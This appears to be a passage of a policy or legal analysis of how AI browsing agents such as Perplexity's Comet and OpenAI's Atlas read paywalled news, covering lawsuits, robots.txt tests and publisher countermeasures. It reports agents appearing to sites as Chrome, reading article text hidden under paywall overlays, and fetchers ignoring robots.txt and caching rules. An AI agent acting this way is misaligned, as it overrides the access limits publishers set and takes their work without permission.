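American publishers made their fullest case against browsing agents in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Amazon sued in November 2025 because the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser was working inside customers' Amazon accounts while appearing to the site as Google Chrome. Two publishers' trade bodies filed briefs supporting Amazon in April 2026. One was the News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 publishers. The other was Digital Content Next, whose members include *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, Bloomberg and Condé Nast, according to Tobitt's (2026) Press Gazette article, *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*. Most of the objections apply equally to Atlas because it also looked like Chrome to websites.

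### What publishers say they lose

Subscriptions and advertising are news publishers' largest sources of revenue, according to the News/Media Alliance, and both depend on people passing through a registration page or a paywall. Someone who can get an article from an agent has less reason to subscribe. Advertisers pay to reach people, and Digital Content Next said that Salon, a digital publisher, lost a mid-sized advertising buyer worried about how many of the site's visitors were not human.

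The evidence for lost subscriptions is thin. The Alliance notes that the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* turned 60.4% more readers into subscribers after it introduced registration. That is a good reason to require registration, but it does not measure how many subscriptions publishers lose to agents. *MIT Technology Review* lost a subscription in October 2025 only if the person asking for the article would otherwise have paid. Lost visits are better documented, at least for AI summaries. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time.

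Publishers also object that they have no record of when machines read their articles. Digital Content Next told the court that publishers who cannot tell agents from subscribers will miscount their audiences, and that the data they use to find new subscribers may become unusable. Publishers can either pay to detect agents, which Digital Content Next expects to become an "arms race", or let agents read without seeing the advertisements.

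The third objection is that publishers lose bargaining power, because an AI company has less reason to sign a licensing agreement if its product can get the text anyway. The Alliance warns that unenforceable access controls reduce the value of licences. Digital Content Next went further, describing an agent that commercialises articles without permission as taking "a perpetual license of unlimited scope" for nothing. Tobitt notes that Perplexity does pay some publishers, including Gannett, *Le Monde* and the *Los Angeles Times*.

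The term "perpetual license" overstates what happened in the Columbia test. A licensing agreement lets an AI company use a publisher's articles for all its customers, but the agent fetched one article for one person. The term is more accurate if the company keeps the text or uses it to answer other people.

### The agent as the reader's assistant

Perplexity replied that Comet is a browser and its user is the visitor. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* quotes the company's comparison: Perplexity isn't visiting Amazon when someone opens the site in Comet, just as Apple isn't when someone uses Safari. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, supported Perplexity, arguing that only the user's computer communicates with Amazon's servers, according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs To Court*. The American Civil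 Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute worried about reporters and researchers who use automated tools. Digital Content Next disagreed, saying that keeping the ban on Comet "will advance, not harm, journalism", according to MediaPost's *News Industry At Odds With Free Speech Advocates Over Amazon's Perplexity Ban*.

The reply is strong when the user is a logged-in subscriber, who has paid for the article and could also have a screen reader read it aloud.

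The News/Media Alliance disagrees, arguing that only the site's owner can authorise access, so a subscriber cannot pass her access on to a company that the owner has told to stay out. It says she may use an agent only if the site and the agent's operator have an agreement. Taken literally, this would give every publisher a veto over the software its subscribers read with. The publishers have a better argument about how the content might be used after the agent opens it. Digital Content Next fears that an agent using one subscriber's login could extract everything she can open and repackage it for its parent company's profit. That would make the agent different from a screen reader, whose maker doesn't usually sell other people answers drawn from what a subscriber reads.

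The reply is weak for a reader with no subscription. An agent acting with its user's permission has no more right to an article than the user does, and *MIT Technology Review* had asked this user to subscribe. A defender of the agent has to argue instead that the magazine's server sent the article to everyone who opened the page. That argument about how the site was built has some force, since even the Alliance accepts that visiting pages "viewable without logging in" would not by itself break the US anti-hacking law. But this concession doesn't clearly cover an article that software can read under an overlay that hides it from people.

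### OpenAI's rules for browsed content

On the day it launched Atlas, OpenAI said that by default it did not train its models on what users browsed. Users could opt in through a setting called "include web browsing". Even then, OpenAI would not train on pages that blocked GPTBot, its crawler for training data.

A separate, optional feature called browser memories kept "key details" from the pages a user visited so that ChatGPT could use them later. Users could view and archive these memories, and deleting the browsing history deleted the memories made from it. Users could also stop ChatGPT from reading a particular site.

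The Columbia Journalism Review treated browser memories as the opt-in for training, but in OpenAI's announcement they were a separate setting. Browsed text could also enter training through chats. If a user had allowed training on chats in ChatGPT, that permission applied in Atlas too, and it covered web pages attached through the sidebar and any memories that informed the chat.

OpenAI did not say explicitly whether its exclusion for pages that block GPTBot still applied once the agent had copied an article's text into a chat. It also did not say whether nine thousand words that the agent had printed in its answer counted as an attached page or as part of the conversation. The announcement gave no deadline for deleting such text.

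Publishers also had much less control than users. Blocking GPTBot kept a page out of training, but OpenAI did not say this would stop the agent from reading the page or keep its main points out of a user's browser memories. The Columbia Journalism Review concluded that it was unclear how much OpenAI was learning from paywalled material. Its article cites OpenAI's data policy but includes no response from OpenAI to the findings.

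### robots.txt and fetches made for a user

OpenAI's promise about GPTBot does not cover ChatGPT-User, the fetcher that ChatGPT uses when someone asks about a page. Chen and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts these fetches. Anthropic says its bots respect robots.txt and makes no exception for user-initiated fetches. The robots.txt standard covers crawlers and does not mention user-initiated fetches, so each company decides whether to apply the rules to them.

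Chen and colleagues tested the fetchers by setting up two websites, putting unguessable codes in the pages, and asking AI services questions they could answer only by reading the pages. They recorded every request between September and November 2026. ChatGPT-User never requested robots.txt, while 99.9% of page requests from Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, came within an hour after it requested the file.

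The study concludes that OpenAI does not honour robots.txt, which is slightly stronger than its test supports. Both sites allowed every crawler on every page, so no fetcher was disallowed. A fetcher that does not read robots.txt can hardly obey it, unless it gets the rules from another of the company's crawlers. A more direct test would disallow ChatGPT-User and check whether it still fetched the pages. The study did not include Atlas's agent.

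In October 2025, by contrast, the standard ChatGPT turned down the Columbia researchers' request, citing a block on OpenAI's crawlers. OpenAI may have applied robots.txt to these fetches then and stopped later, or the magazine's server may have refused the request, which works whether or not the visitor reads robots.txt. When Chen and colleagues' server returned a "forbidden" error, OpenAI's fetcher made one request and did not retry. A publisher can therefore still keep out the standard chatbot by refusing requests that carry the name ChatGPT-User, although that rule would not have affected Atlas.

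### Whether reading the hidden text is circumvention

US copyright law may give a publisher a claim over the retrieval itself, separate from any claim about copying. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if access to the work ordinarily requires information or a process that the copyright owner has authorised. Circumvention includes decrypting a work, or avoiding, bypassing or deactivating the measure, without the owner's permission.

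An overlay fits this definition awkwardly. A person has to log in to read the article, and a password is the kind of information the definition requires. But software can read the same text without a password because the server has already sent it. Recent rulings on robots.txt and bot detection are relevant, though neither involved an overlay.

On 15 December 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Sidney Stein (2025) dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented the publisher's robots.txt files. He compared such a file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to the lawn. He added that even if the file did control access, ignoring it would not be circumvention, which requires disabling or voiding the measure, for example by decryption or breaking in. Three days later, he refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations that OpenAI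 had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass robots.txt, because the file still had no effect on a bot whose maker chose not to follow it.

These rulings make robots.txt a poor basis for a section 1201 claim, at least in that court. They do not decide whether a paywall is an access control, and Ziff Davis mostly does not use paywalls. They also did not affect Ziff Davis's copyright claims over OpenAI's training and ChatGPT's outputs. But Stein's second reason could weaken a section 1201 claim by a publisher whose paywall is an overlay. An agent that reads the page's underlying text disables nothing, and the subscription box stays on the screen. An agent that deleted the box first would be closer to circumvention, although the reader would get the same article.

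A ruling in a case brought by the discussion site Reddit is more helpful to publishers. It concerned SearchGuard, the system Google uses to keep automated programs out of its search results. Reddit accused Perplexity and SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, of getting past SearchGuard to collect Reddit posts. The two companies argued that SearchGuard could not be an access control because people could read the same results freely. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut to everyone else.

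An overlay stops people and lets software through, the reverse of SearchGuard. If a measure can control access while admitting one kind of visitor, a publisher could argue that an overlay does too. The analogy is imperfect because SearchGuard withholds the page from the programs it stops, whereas a browser receives the whole page despite the overlay.

The Reddit ruling might fit *MIT Technology Review*'s other barrier better. If the magazine's server blocked AI visitors by name, it was separating software from people, as SearchGuard does. Reddit's complaint also listed fake user-agent strings among SerpApi's methods. OpenAI could answer that Atlas was built on Chromium and was not faking anything. The judge decided only whether Reddit's allegations, if true, would support a claim. Another federal court had dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi because Google had not alleged enough about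 its licences.

### Whether the user or the vendor is responsible

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit attributed the Comet agent's visits to the user (Judge Milan Smith, opinion of 4 August 2026). The case concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Comet's agent took screenshots on the user's machine and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which replied with instructions but never contacted Amazon's servers directly. The court therefore treated the agent as a tool and the user as the person gaining access, and lifted an order that had barred Comet from Amazon's site.

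The court was also concerned that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, its users might be criminally liable for helping, and doubted that Congress had intended this. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit turned down Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban.

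Atlas also ran on the user's computer, so the same reasoning would probably have protected OpenAI from an anti-hacking claim. But Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in that law and its Californian counterpart, and to the facts before the court. Those facts may be incomplete even for Comet, because it retrieved an article hidden under an overlay, and a screenshot would not have shown that text. The court did not consider copyright or section 1201, and it left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service.

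The result also depends on how the company builds its agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that an agent that contacts a site directly from its maker's servers might get a different result. OpenAI's current cloud browser works this way, though publishers can block it because it signs its requests. An agent on the user's own machine is harder to block and, after this ruling, probably safer for its maker under the anti-hacking law. This is unfortunate for publishers because it gives companies a reason to build agents that publishers cannot detect.

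Responsibility under section 1201 could fall differently for Atlas than in the Reddit case. There, Loeb & Loeb report, the judge found it plausible that Perplexity itself was circumventing because it set the parameters and ran the queries. With Atlas, a user asked for the text and OpenAI's model worked out how to get it, so either the user or OpenAI could be the one who circumvented. A separate provision of section 1201 covers those who make or market circumvention tools, but it would be harder to use against OpenAI, which marketed Atlas as a general-purpose browser.

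The cases so far do not make it clear that a retrieval like Atlas's broke the law, though a court may yet find that it did. *OpenAI's Atlas AI Browser Bypasses Paywalls and Raises Data Security Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, is therefore far too confident in calling the use of AI browsers on paywalled articles "a clear violation of legal protections for copyrighted content". The page labels this explanation as machine-generated and warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official view. The entry draws on press coverage and cites no ruling.

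### What publishers can do now

Blocking AI visitors by default would not have stopped the retrieval. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) reported that Cloudflare announced in July 2025, more than three months before the Columbia test, that it would block AI crawlers unless a site's owner let them in. But the policy works only against crawlers that Cloudflare can recognise. Stricter blocking would also inconvenience ordinary readers. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, had warned in *MIT Technology Review* itself that the fight against crawlers was forcing them through more logins and human-verification tests.

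Charging per request has the same limitation. Under Cloudflare's experimental "pay per crawl", a publisher sets one price per request for its whole site. The site can charge only if it knows that a visitor is an AI company's software, so Atlas would have read the article for free.

Even when fetchers identify themselves, charging per fetch doesn't pay publishers for every use of an article. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI stored a copy of a page for about 30 minutes and used it to answer questions from different accounts. If fifty people asked about an article in that time, the publisher could be paid only once. Anthropic and xAI reused copies for a day or more. Web pages can include instructions on how long a copy may be reused, but in the tests OpenAI and xAI ignored them, and Anthropic followed only one of them, inconsistently.

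Machine-readable terms would not have stopped Atlas either, if following them was as voluntary as following robots.txt. A refusal in such terms might later help show that the company knew the publisher objected. After the Ziff Davis rulings, though, it would not count as an access control merely because reputable companies follow it.

Terms that bind people may be more useful. Ropes & Gray advises site owners to address AI-assisted access explicitly in their terms of service, and points to LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ. An appeals court ruled against LinkedIn on the anti-hacking law, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Publishers can most easily enforce a contract against subscribers, who have accepted its terms and paid. A reader who only opens a page and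 sees an overlay may not have agreed to anything. Such terms might have supported a claim after the October retrieval, but they could not have prevented it.

A licensing agreement between OpenAI and *MIT Technology Review* would have changed the terms of the retrieval without blocking it. Depending on the contract, OpenAI might have paid the magazine and had permission to show a summary or the full text. Perplexity would have needed its own agreement for Comet. The magazine would have had to be able to withhold its articles to get a good price, and a server-side paywall would have let it withhold them from readers without a subscription.
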